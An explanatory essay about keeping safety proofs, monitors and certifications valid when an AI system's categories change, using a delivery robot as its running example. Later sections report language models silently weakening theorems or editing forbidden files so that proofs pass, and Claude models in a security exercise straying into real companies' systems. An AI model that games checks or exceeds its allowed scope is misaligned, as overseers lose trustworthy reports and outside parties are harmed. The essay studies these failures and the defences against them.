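| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
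| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her early enough, and the software tracked her until the impact, but the class and history it had for her never together implied that she was crossing the road. Two readings with the same label were enough for it to predict a moving path, but that path followed the traffic lane because vehicles and bicycles were supposed to go there.

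Classification as a "pedestrian" might not have been enough either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it might predict that someone would cross only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and could use their observed velocity. The NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times without the company correcting the omission.

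The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard.

The death had causes besides the categories. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road, and lists oversight failures at Uber as contributing factors. The operator had been looking down at her phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

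After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its earlier positions when its class changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation that Uber itself ran on the recorded sensor data. In the simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software contained other changes too, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed.

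When the delivery company splits a class, the detector can start switching between the new labels for the same person. Under the old scheme, somebody pushing off on a scooter was labelled a pedestrian throughout. After the split, the detector may label her a walker, then a rider, then a walker again. If the robot's tracker starts afresh at each change, the robot loses its estimate of her speed just when it needs it. A test that scores single images would not reveal this, because both labels might be defensible in every image. The engineers have to replay whole encounters and check that each person's track continues when the label changes.

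### Verified parts in unverified surroundings

In the Tempe case, a model failed within a few seconds. People can also keep relying on a justification after the machine it was written for has changed. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. According to the inquiry board's July 1996 report, the guidance software could not convert a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer because the value was too large.

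The software came from Ariane 4. Its engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such an error, protected four, and left three unprotected because they judged that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. This reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different early trajectory and built up horizontal velocity much faster, so one of the unprotected variables took values that the old analysis had excluded. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. The code that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

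The board found that the requirements for the guidance unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory data, so a check against those requirements could not have exposed the problem. In the formula's terms, the engineers had kept $\hat{G}$ and changed $w$ and $e$ without testing $A$ again.

Software with machine-checked proofs has the same weakness where the proved part meets the rest of the system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three formally verified systems that each run across several computers. Some of the bugs could crash servers or give clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

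The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved, which is a strong result in favour of proof. The bugs in the connecting layer mostly involved false assumptions about the surroundings, so they belong to the model gap. The specification bugs belong to the requirement gap, and the tool bugs undermine the condition on which a proof closes the evaluation gap. IronFleet, one of the three systems, is also on Krentsel and colleagues' list of projects that have established formal guarantees for real systems. Its place there is consistent with these findings, because the guarantees cover the proved part under its stated assumptions.

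A model gap can also arise from limits on the size of a number. Programmable logic controllers are small computers that run pumps, burners and conveyors. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) point out in *ESBMC-Arduino* that the usual open-source verifiers for these controllers treat integers as effectively unlimited, whereas the cheaper Arduino boards use 16-bit integers, which stop at 32,767. Suppose a program multiplies a tank's sensor reading by 100 and sounds an alarm when the result exceeds 30,000. At a reading of 400, the result in the model is 40,000 and the alarm sounds, but on the board the result wraps round to −25,536 and the alarm doesn't sound.

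The obvious remedy is to verify the program with 16-bit arithmetic, but this can raise false alarms if the verifier isn't given the true input ranges. When Dantas and colleagues verified 123 real programs this way, the verifier reported overflows in 54, all of them false alarms. Its analysis included sensor readings such as −32,764, although a 10-bit sensor input gives only values from 0 to 1,023. All 54 alarms disappeared when the researchers added the true ranges.

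They found genuine overflows only in programs they had built for the purpose, so the defect is real but apparently rare in public code. They also worked only with models, not on a physical board.

The false alarms show the risk of updating a proof one category at a time. Correcting only the integers produced a model with small integers and impossible sensors, which matched no real machine. If the delivery company's engineers added riders at 6 m/s to the robot's model but didn't limit where a rider could first appear, they would get collisions with riders who suddenly appear half a metre away. The engineers have to add a rider's speed and the distance at which the robot can detect her at the same time.

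### Deriving a monitor from the proof

If engineers can't prove that the model matches the world, they can at least check the match while the robot runs, using a program called a runtime monitor. The monitor has to react while the robot can still stop, because an alarm on contact with a pedestrian would come too late.

ModelPlex is a method for deriving such a monitor from the proved model. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, summarise it and extend it to machines whose sensors and motors are inexact. They start from a proof of the form

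$$A \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\, S.$$

Here $\alpha$ is one cycle of the model, including the controller's decision and the motion that follows, and the star means any number of cycles. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the whole formula means that if the assumptions hold at the start, the system is safe after every run. To prove it, engineers find an invariant $J$, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after every cycle. For the robot, $J$ could be that the nearest pedestrian is farther away than the robot's stopping distance at its current speed.

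The monitor then compares each measurement with the next. Let $x$ stand for the measured values before a cycle and $x^+$ for those after it. The monitor has to decide whether the model has at least one run that leads from the first to the second, which the method writes with angle brackets:

$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x^+ = x).$$

In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, a quantity $x$ grows at the rate $x^2 + x$. This model allows $x$ to change from 2 to 3, but not from 2 to 1. Within the scope of the brackets, $x$ has the value that the model's run produces.

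A robot can't search through all possible runs several times a second. ModelPlex therefore does the work in advance, using a proof to turn the condition into plain arithmetic on the measured values. For a simplified version of the robot, let $d$ be the gap, $v$ the robot's speed and $\varepsilon$ the time between measurements, and let the person approach at some speed $u$ of at most 2 m/s. The model allows the new gap $d^+$ if there is a permitted $u$ for which $d^+ = d - (v+u)\varepsilon$. Eliminating $u$ leaves

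$$d - d^+ \le (v + 2)\,\varepsilon.$$

With the robot moving at 2 m/s and measurements 0.1 s apart, the gap may shrink by at most 0.4 m from one measurement to the next. A rider approaching at 6 m/s shrinks it by 0.8 m, so the monitor raises an alarm at the second measurement without needing a class called "rider".

Engineers can apply a similar check to the controller's commands before they take effect. In this example, the robot may continue at 2 m/s for another half second only if the gap exceeds 5 m. If an unverified learned planner proposes to continue when the gap is 4 m, the monitor rejects the command. The central theorem about ModelPlex is that the system is safe as long as the current measurements and commands satisfy the monitor's condition, so the engineers don't have to prove anything about the planner.

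### What the fallback needs

When the condition is false, a simpler controller takes over, which Mitsch and Platzer call the fallback. They require every command it issues to pass the monitor. They prove two results about it, and the difference between these results matters for new categories.

A bad command is fully recoverable because the fallback replaces it before the motors act. The invariant $J$ continues to hold, provided the physical world then behaves as the model describes.

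A mismatch between the world and the model is harder to recover from, because the monitor detects it only from its effects. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over when the mismatch began, but the alarm comes after that. Their result also assumes that motion under the fallback follows the model, and braking the robot won't make a rider who has already exceeded the model's speed limit slow down.

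The engineers therefore have to give the fallback its own margin. Suppose the alarm comes 0.1 s after detection and triggers the brakes immediately. The robot then covers 1.2 m in 1.1 s while the rider covers 6.6 m, so the required distance is 7.8 m and the robot stops with 20 cm to spare. If the alarm instead goes through the normal controller, which takes 0.5 s to react, the required distance is 11.8 m, more than the 11 m the robot needed without a monitor. Even the version that stops in time assumes a rider speed of 6 m/s, so the engineers have to consider fast road users when designing the fallback.

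Imprecise sensors reduce the margin further. Mitsch and Platzer's extension replaces exact values with intervals, so the monitor checks whether any true values consistent with the readings would fit the model. If each distance reading may be wrong by up to 25 cm, the errors in two readings can add up to half a metre, and the monitor must allow the distance to shrink by that much more. For readings 0.1 s apart, this raises the limit from 0.4 m to 0.9 m, so the monitor may miss a rider who closes 0.8 m.

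Comparing readings further apart in time helps. After 0.3 s the gap has shrunk by 2.4 m, which the sensors report as at least 1.9 m, above the 1.7 m limit. The alarm is then certain, but the robot would need 9.4 m to stop and has only 8 m. The company would need a more precise sensor, a longer detection range or a slower robot, and it can calculate this before anyone gets hurt.

### Quantities that a monitor doesn't receive

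The gap monitor catches the rider because the robot's ontology already included distance, but it works only if the detector reports her. If the detector classifies her as background, the software has no gap to compare, and the monitor's condition stays true until the collision. Li and colleagues rarely found this kind of perception assumption in published proofs.

The monitor also needs two measurements of the same person. The Uber software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. A monitor that used those tracks would have lost the earlier measurements at each change, which happened several times in the four seconds before the crash. The delivery company should therefore compare distances by position rather than by labelled track. Otherwise, the new boundary between walkers and riders could disable the monitor that protects the riders.

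Some hazards occur while the monitored quantities stay within their limits. A rider may swerve around the robot and fall without the gap dropping below the permitted value. If she crashes into a stationary robot, the robot has still met the requirement to stop before contact. Tuning the 0.4 m limit will not fix either case. The first needs another monitored quantity, such as the rider's sideways motion, and the second needs another requirement.

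Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for each important assumption that engineers can observe, but warn that monitors derived from the same documents as the system may have the same omissions. They want operators to review the monitors and add independent measurements. On the robot, a separate proximity sensor could report anything that comes close, however the detector classifies it. The company could also use a log of near approaches for a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold tied to a claim. Engineers still can't tell from an alarm alone which assumption failed, and they have to find out before they can repair the proof.

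Language models have had the same problem with the categories "simulated" and "real". Krentsel and colleagues describe security exercises in which Claude models, made by Anthropic, had to break into practice targets. The models were told there was no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the environment. In three of 141,006 reviewed runs, the models reached the production systems of real organisations and carried on as though these were part of the exercise. A monitor that took its list of targets from the exercise would have had no entry for a real company, whereas one on the network connection would have needed only to detect traffic leaving an environment that was supposed to be closed.

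## Carrying a proof over to a revised model

A monitor can stop the robot when somebody approaches faster than the model allows, but the delivery company would prefer a proof that covers riders. Its engineers have to add riders to the model and work out how much of the old stopping proof still applies. One way is to look for a map from every behavior of the new model to a behavior that was already possible in the old one.

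### Refinement maps

Here, a model is a set of states, some of them starting states, and a rule for which steps between states are possible. A safety property requires that certain bad states never occur. For the robot, the bad states are those in which it touches somebody while still moving.

The standard method comes from Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. They wanted to show that a detailed specification correctly implements a more abstract one. Here the new model takes the place of the detailed specification, and the old model takes the place of the abstract one. A refinement map $f$ assigns a state of the old model to every state of the new one. To carry over a safety property, it has to meet three conditions:

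- If $s$ is a starting state of the new model, then $f(s)$ is a starting state of the old one.
- If the new model can step from $s$ to $t$, then the old model can step from $f(s)$ to $f(t)$, or else $f(s) = f(t)$.
- The map preserves the visible quantities, which here are the robot's speed and the gap between the robot and the person.

To prove that this works, let the new model run through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ The first condition makes $f(s_0)$ a starting state of the old model. The second ensures that each later $f(s_i)$ either follows from the previous state by a step the old model allows or equals it. The sequence $f(s_0), f(s_1), f(s_2), \ldots$ is therefore a run of the old model, perhaps with pauses. The old theorem covers every such run, so no $f(s_i)$ is a collision. Whether a state is a collision depends only on the gap and the speed, which the map preserves, so no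 $s_i$ is a collision either.

Suppose first that a city rule held scooters to 2 m/s on the pavement. The engineers add a label $k$, "walker" or "rider", to each state, which becomes $(d, v, k)$ for the gap, the robot's speed and the label. The map $f(d, v, k) = (d, v)$ just forgets the label. Every movement in the new model was already possible in the old one. If the detector switches somebody's label, the old state stays the same, which the second condition permits. The old proof then covers the new model without any new mathematics. (Conservative extension compares what two theories entail, whereas a refinement map compares what two machines can do.)

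If riders travel at 6 m/s and the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the gap can shrink twice as fast as the old model permits. The forgetful map fails at a step where this happens. Any other map would fail too, because the earlier calculation showed that the new model contains a run in which the robot hits a rider while still moving. If a refinement map existed, the proof above would show that this run was impossible.

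In other cases, there may be no map even though the new model does nothing the old one ruled out. For example, the old state might record how long ago the robot first saw a person, while the new state doesn't. Engineers can then add a history variable, which records the past without affecting what the machine does. If the old model fixed at first sight whether a person would stop, and the new model leaves this open until later, they need a prophecy variable, which records a guess about the future. In the 1991 journal version, Abadi and Lamport prove that with these variables a map exists whenever the new specification implements the old one and three technical conditions hold. Lamport and Merz concede in *Prophecy Made Simple* (2020) that the original prophecy variables were difficult to use in practice, and they propose an easier kind.

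### Three ways to deal with riders

The company can slow the robot down, extend its detection range or keep it away from riders. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, braking at 2 m/s² and a rider approaching at 6 m/s, a robot travelling at speed $v$ has to detect her at a distance of more than

$$D(v) = 3 + 3.5v + 0.25v^2.$$

The rider covers the 3 m while the robot reacts. Setting $D(v) = 8$ gives $v = \sqrt{69} - 7$, or about 1.3 m/s. At exactly 1.3 m/s the robot has only 3 cm to spare. A limit of 1.2 m/s would be more sensible because it leaves 44 cm.

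Slowing the robot doesn't restore the refinement map, because a rider still moves in a way the old model excludes. The engineers need a new theorem, but they may be able to reuse the old argument. If the proof uses symbols for the robot's speed, the person's speed and the detection range, the engineers only have to put in new numbers. They have to redo the proof if it uses fixed values such as "2 m/s" throughout.

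The company needs evidence for the new numbers. It has to measure how fast riders go in its delivery area, since a rider at 8 m/s would lower the limit to about 0.85 m/s. It has to show that the detector finds riders, and not just walkers, at 8 m. It also has to test whether the robot keeps to its limit downhill. On wet leaves that halve the braking, the limit falls to about 0.7 m/s. The company also has to recheck the evidence about cars, because at 1.2 m/s the robot takes 10 seconds to cross a 12 m road instead of 6.

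To keep moving at 2 m/s, the robot must be able to detect riders more than 11 m away. The old recordings don't show that it can if they were made with a different sensor, or if the riders in them first appeared closer than that. For a target of one miss in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 new encounters with riders at that distance, including some at dusk and in rain, with no misses. Even a better sensor can't see through a parked van, so where a rider can first appear 5 m away, the robot has to slow to about 0.5 m/s, however far it can detect riders in the open.

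Excluding riders is the only option that makes the old proof apply unchanged, because the map that drops the label works again if no rider ever appears. The company then needs evidence about the place where the robots work. Suppose surveyors spend 3,000 hours on the chosen pavements and see no riders. If riders turn up independently, the 95 per cent upper bound on their rate is one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 50 robots, each working ten hours a day, could still meet one every two days. The company would probably need physical barriers. A speed limit looks like the better starting point, because the company controls its robots but not the pavement.

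### When the data types in a proof change

Engineers usually write long proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. In a proof assistant, changing categories often means changing a data type, which can break proofs whose ideas are still sound. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) presents Pumpkin Pi, a tool that repairs such proofs in Coq, now called Rocq.

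A person writes a Coq proof as a script of commands, and Coq compiles the script into a much more detailed proof term. Pumpkin Pi rewrites the term so that it refers only to the new type, then suggests a new script. The old and new types must be equivalent, which means that a function $g$ takes old values to new ones and a function $h$ takes them back, with $h(g(a)) = a$ for every old value $a$ and $g(h(b)) = b$ for every new value $b$. In the simplest example, somebody swaps the two cases in the definition of a list. The tool can then repair the entire list module of Coq's standard library.

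Ringer and colleagues tried eight kinds of change. For four of them, the tool can automatically find the two functions and prove that they are inverses. An engineer at the company Galois used this automation to name the fields of machine-generated data while verifying part of TLS, the protocol that secures internet connections. With the tool, the researchers converted lists to vectors of a stated length in hours, after struggling for days by hand. The tool saved no time when they added a new case to a small programming language, and it took about as long as manual repair for a change from unary to binary numbers.

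Most changes to an ontology are not equivalences. When the robot's engineers add a label to each person, $h$ can drop the label, but $g$ has to supply one that the old model doesn't contain. If $g$ labels everyone a walker, applying $h$ and then $g$ turns a rider into a walker. A refinement map needs only the direction that drops the label, although the engineers also have to check every step. Renaming classes is an equivalence, so the tool could handle it. The tool could partly handle an added class such as "other robot", because the new type is equivalent to the old type plus the new cases, but somebody would still have to prove the theorem for the new cases. If the labelling guide moves a boundary, the type doesn't change, so the tool has nothing to repair.

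A later extension, *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2023), may help with merged classes. It handles types in which several values count as the same. If "adult" and "child" count as the same, the old type is equivalent to one with a single class, "person". The engineers then have to show that every function treats adults and children alike, but a rule to slow down near children does not. In *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences*, Kavvos and Ringer (2026) found that this kind of repair does not depend on univalence, a principle under which equivalent types count as equal. Researchers had previously thought that it did.

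Even a perfect equivalence would not solve the robot's main problem, because the 2 m/s limit is an assumption of the theorem and the tool would copy it into the new version.

### What it costs to maintain a proof

The best-known figures on proof effort come from seL4, a small operating system kernel. The original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and the developers recorded how much effort early changes took.

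| Change | Cost of redoing the proof |
|---|---|
| Local optimisation with no visible effect | Low, roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| New system call that combines existing ones | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A faster way for programs to reply to each other | About a person-year |

The faster reply mechanism changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but updating the proof took 17 per cent of the original proof effort because the mechanism violated assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. Splitting the concept "pedestrian" could be a change of this kind. A seL4 developer on the project's mailing list calls predicting the effort of redoing a proof "a bit of a black art".

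Those figures date from 2009, and language models have since greatly reduced the effort that some of this work takes. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. The proof is about the compiled program, so any edit to the source can shift addresses and break proofs everywhere. After each edit, an agent repaired all of them within several hours. Changing a specification was the slowest part, because it often meant modifying many files, and each round of revision took about an hour. A new ontology usually changes specifications, so the company can expect less help than the repair times suggest. Proof development for seL4 is still largely human-driven, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which presents a language model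 for proving seL4 theorems.

### Repairs that change the theorem

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is still the one the engineers wanted. A language model can therefore get a broken proof to pass by weakening the theorem.

In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve broken proofs to repair in the proof assistant Isabelle, testing five workflows over 180 runs. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 runs, but in six of these the model had changed text it was not allowed to edit. In one, it added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption, and in the other five it deleted text around the proof. All six came from workflows in which the model could edit the whole file and try again after a failure.

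When the model could return only the body of the proof, it made 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and no forbidden changes. The corresponding whole-file workflow made 31 valid repairs and three forbidden changes, so the restriction reduced valid repairs only slightly. The benchmark is small and comes from the researchers' own projects. Real breakages also seem harder to repair than artificial ones. The three workflows with repeated attempts repaired every proof that the researchers had deliberately removed, but only 11 to 14 of 18 cases from the projects' actual history.

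*BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) restricts the model in a similar way in Lean, another proof assistant. The model can edit a plan of intermediate results but not the target theorem. With one of the two models tested, this restricted editing solved almost as many localised failures as free editing, and rewriting the whole file cost about twice as much per solved case.

Small edits can add up over a long project. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) describe a proof they developed with ChatGPT about a controller for two connected water tanks. Isabelle accepted the finished version, but when the researchers compared it with their first outline, 16 of the 100 original definitions and theorems had changed in substance. Some of the changes were legitimate, such as filling in placeholders. But one had replaced "<" with "≤" at the tank's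 capacity, so a completely full tank now counted as safe. The main theorem now assumed three of the four requirements it was supposed to establish. A model could "repair" the robot's proof in the same way by assuming that the robot detects every rider 11 m away, although the sensor's range is 8 m.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) calls silent changes to statements the most concerning behaviour observed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the same problem early in their project, until they put specifications and proofs in separate files and made clear which ones the agents could edit. They also found that a theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed the computer restarted each time with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was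 finished.

### Checking the statement

Woodcock and colleagues therefore accept a repair only if it passes two independent checks. Let $R$ be the original files, $R'$ the repaired files and $C$ a contract that lists what the model may edit. Then

$$\text{Accept}(R, R', C) = \text{Build}(R') \land \text{Conforms}(R, R', C).$$

*Build* means that Isabelle accepts the new files. *Conforms* means that everything outside the permitted region is byte-for-byte identical and that the new files contain no forbidden command, such as one that accepts a theorem without proof.

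This works when the theorem should stay the same, but adding riders requires a new one. The company's engineers should write the new statement and its definitions themselves, have somebody compare them with the safety case, and only then let a model work on the proof.

They also have to protect the definitions, because a theorem can change while its text stays the same. "The robot stops before contact with any pedestrian" becomes much weaker if somebody adds "moving at no more than 2 m/s" to the definition of a pedestrian. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, guard against this in Lean by computing a fingerprint for each theorem or definition $d$:

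$$R(d) = H\big(F(d), \{(u, R(u)) : u \in D(d)\}\big).$$

Here $R$ is the fingerprint, not a set of files. $F(d)$ identifies the content of $d$ after Lean has expanded its notation, $D(d)$ is the set of definitions within the project that $d$ depends on, and $H$ is a hash function, whose output in practice changes whenever its input does. Editing the definition of a pedestrian therefore changes the fingerprint of every theorem that depends on it, and the tool sends any of those theorems that were already approved back to a reviewer. Engineers can also lock a statement or definition so that the tool blocks any patch that changes it, and limit the axioms a proof may use.

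Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The tool sent back 118 of 12,898 simulated approvals. Methods that compared only text either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many approvals. In 344 runs with a language model agent, no change to a locked statement got through.

The tool can also help a reviewer judge whether a new statement is meaningful. It can drop an assumption and search for a counterexample to check whether the theorem needs that assumption. It can replace the conclusion with "false", and if the theorem is still provable, its assumptions contradict each other. This would catch a theorem that assumes all pedestrians move at 2 m/s or less and that riders are pedestrians moving at 6 m/s. From those assumptions, anyone could prove that the robot stops for every rider in its path.

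None of these checks covers the labelling guide, which isn't written in Lean. But an approval in ProofPatch also lapses when the plain-language description of the theorem changes. The company could put the guide's definition of "pedestrian" in that description, so that changing the definition would trigger a new review.

### Re-verification after a patch

A patch can introduce errors, so engineers have to recheck the whole model, not just the claim they repaired. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, did this for the card payment software in his own restaurant. He used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The normal payment process was correct, but he found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In the most serious one, staff could cancel a payment while the card terminal was still setting it up,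 and the customer could then pay a charge that the till had recorded as cancelled.

Dubray wrote a patch with the help of Claude models and checked the revised model with five kinds of failure enabled at once. The original errors were gone, but the patch could record a partial payment and mark the order as paid before rejecting the payment. While preparing a second patch, he found that a recovery routine in the first would record rejected partial payments again. The final version passed in all 376 reachable states.

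Another of the errors was one that the model checker could not have found. When the till sends the same payment request twice, the payment company replies with an error message. Dubray's software expected the wrong format for this message, and so did his test simulator, because both came from the same misunderstanding. He found the mistake by sending a duplicate request to the payment company's own test server. The delivery company could run a similar test by having people ride past the robot at measured speeds and comparing the recorded gaps with those in the new model.

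## What triggers a new review or certification

After a company has relabelled its tests and repaired its proof, it still has to find out whether it may release the update on its own authority. A re-certification trigger is a stated condition that requires the company to seek a new review, assessment or approval. Laws and standards contain such triggers, and a company can add its own to the safety case. Most triggers concern the software or events in operation, and an edit to a labelling guide may affect neither for months.

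### Changes, measurements and dates

The most familiar trigger is a change to the system. Reviewing every bug fix would be impractical, so the rules usually set a minimum size for a change, but many small changes can each stay below it and still add up. Suppose the delivery company needs a review only when an update shortens the robot's detection distance by more than 3 per cent. The distance starts at 8 m, and the robot needs 5 m to stop for a walker. If every update shortens the distance by 3 per cent, the sixteenth reduces it to 4.9 m, which is less than the robot needs to stop, without any update having triggered a review.

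*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a similar process in daily operation, known as practical drift. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera to follow the runway's centre line. To clear the runway sooner in good weather, its operators might let it stray a little further from the line, or wait longer before disengaging the camera system. No accident follows, so nobody sees the looser limits as violations, and the aircraft runs at a higher risk than anyone approved.

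Definitions can also change gradually. One edition of the labelling guide excludes people pushing a scooter from "pedestrian", the next excludes people standing still on one, and another excludes riders. A reviewer who compares each edition only with its predecessor sees only small edits. Comparing each new version with the last approved one would show the total change, in definitions as well as in software.

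A measurement taken during operation can also trigger a review, for example when the rate of near misses exceeds a limit. It can reveal changes in the robot's surroundings, such as scooters arriving on the pavement, even if nobody has changed the robot. But engineers have to choose in advance what to measure, and they can only choose quantities they have thought of. A company that logs collisions, hard braking and battery faults, but not how fast people move, won't learn that assumption A2 is false until a rider gets hurt or nearly does.

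A review on a fixed date happens even if nobody has noticed a reason for one. Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, for example, a certificate from an independent assessment body lasts at most five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and four years for the other high-risk uses that the Act lists. Reviewers who reread the whole safety case may find an edited labelling guide that set off no other trigger. But a change can go unchecked for months if it happens long before the next review. If a scooter-hire firm opens in February and the annual review is in December, 50 robots that each meet 100 pedestrians a day, 5 per cent of them riders, will have met about 75,000 riders before anyone rechecks A2.

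### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission (an application to sell a device) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its product several times a year could therefore need several submissions a year. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the two together, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

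The FDA explained what a plan for AI should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the FDA's 2025 edition again recommends a plan with three parts. The 2024 edition describes them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states whether people or software will make the change, whether all devices will get the same version, and how often updates will come.
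- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect and label data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the result.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the effect of all of them together.

A manufacturer with an approved plan can release an update and file a record if the change is in the plan's description and the engineers followed the protocol and met the criteria. If the change fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. A significant change that is missing from the plan, or that departs from the protocol, probably needs a new submission. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes the guidance's 2025 edition in the same way. The guidance isn't binding, but the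 statute is, and a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal to sell. The FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

The FDA also guards against small changes that add up. It wants manufacturers to test each modified device against the original version as well as the latest one. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan for changes, the comparison must use the version from before any of those changes. A modified version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

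A plan is optional. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 edition, FDA staff advised manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes in a plan. They also said that a device can have only one authorised version of its plan, and that changing the plan will generally require a new submission.

### Could a plan include a new output category?

The FDA's examples of suitable changes are retraining for better performance on the same kind of data, accepting input from new equipment, and improving results for a particular group of patients. New output categories are not on the list, but the list isn't meant to be complete. More importantly, the change must keep the device within its intended use, and usually within its approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for). The manufacturer must also be able to test the change by methods fixed in advance.

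In some of the 2024 edition's hypothetical cases, the need for a new submission depends on the categories the software detects. In one, software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays also learns to find pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with equal accuracy. The manufacturer needs a new submission because this function wasn't in its plan. Including it in the plan would probably not have helped, since finding a collapsed lung is a new medical purpose.

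In another case, an intensive care alarm sounds when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, the software can also predict instability, and the manufacturer wants to add this to its indications. The alarm would then mean "about to become unstable" as well as "unstable". The plan contained no methods for testing predictions, so the manufacturer again needs a new submission.

The case closest to a redefinition concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrained it for patients with a particular condition, as planned, but had to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new submission, even though the planned change stayed the same. A manufacturer that rewrote its labelling guide between the plan's approval and the tests would probably need one too, however well the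 new model scored.

Splitting a category has a better chance than adding one. Suppose the makers of the feeding-tube software want to split "misplaced" into "in the airway" and "not far enough down". If the software still only moves these X-rays up the radiologist's queue, its use hasn't changed, and combining the two labels reproduces the old output. The plan could state in advance how radiologists will assign the new labels, and the number of cases to collect and highest error rate allowed for each. This seems specific and testable enough, although none of the FDA's six worked examples is a split. The argument would be much weaker if the software also advised doctors on what to do about a tube in the airway.

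Nicholas Petrick, an FDA official, was asked in the webinar about a plan to add AI to conventional software. He gave a reason for caution, which was that the studies AI needs may be very different from those behind the original product and are therefore hard to specify beforehand. A manufacturer has the same difficulty specifying studies for any category it has never tested.

### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

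The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a provider can put a high-risk AI system on the market. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

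Planned changes therefore have an exemption that resembles a PCCP. Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The definition in Article 3(23) isn't limited to learning systems, so it seems to exempt other planned updates too. Unlike in the American system, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, so no outside reviewer has to approve the plan.

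If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, the Act would require its instructions for use to state its accuracy. After a split, the old accuracy figure for "pedestrians" would no longer describe the detector's output, so an unplanned split could affect compliance and require a new assessment. If the company had planned and assessed the split beforehand, it would have a good argument for the exemption.

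An edit to the labelling guide is a harder case, because it may not count as a change to the system until somebody retrains the detector. But the Act defines the intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and technical documentation. If these define "pedestrian" and the company narrows the definition to exclude riders, it has arguably changed the purpose it assessed, even if the software hasn't changed. A company that wanted to avoid a new assessment could argue the opposite. Article 96 leaves the practical application of these rules to guidelines from the European Commission.

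The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the postponement that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

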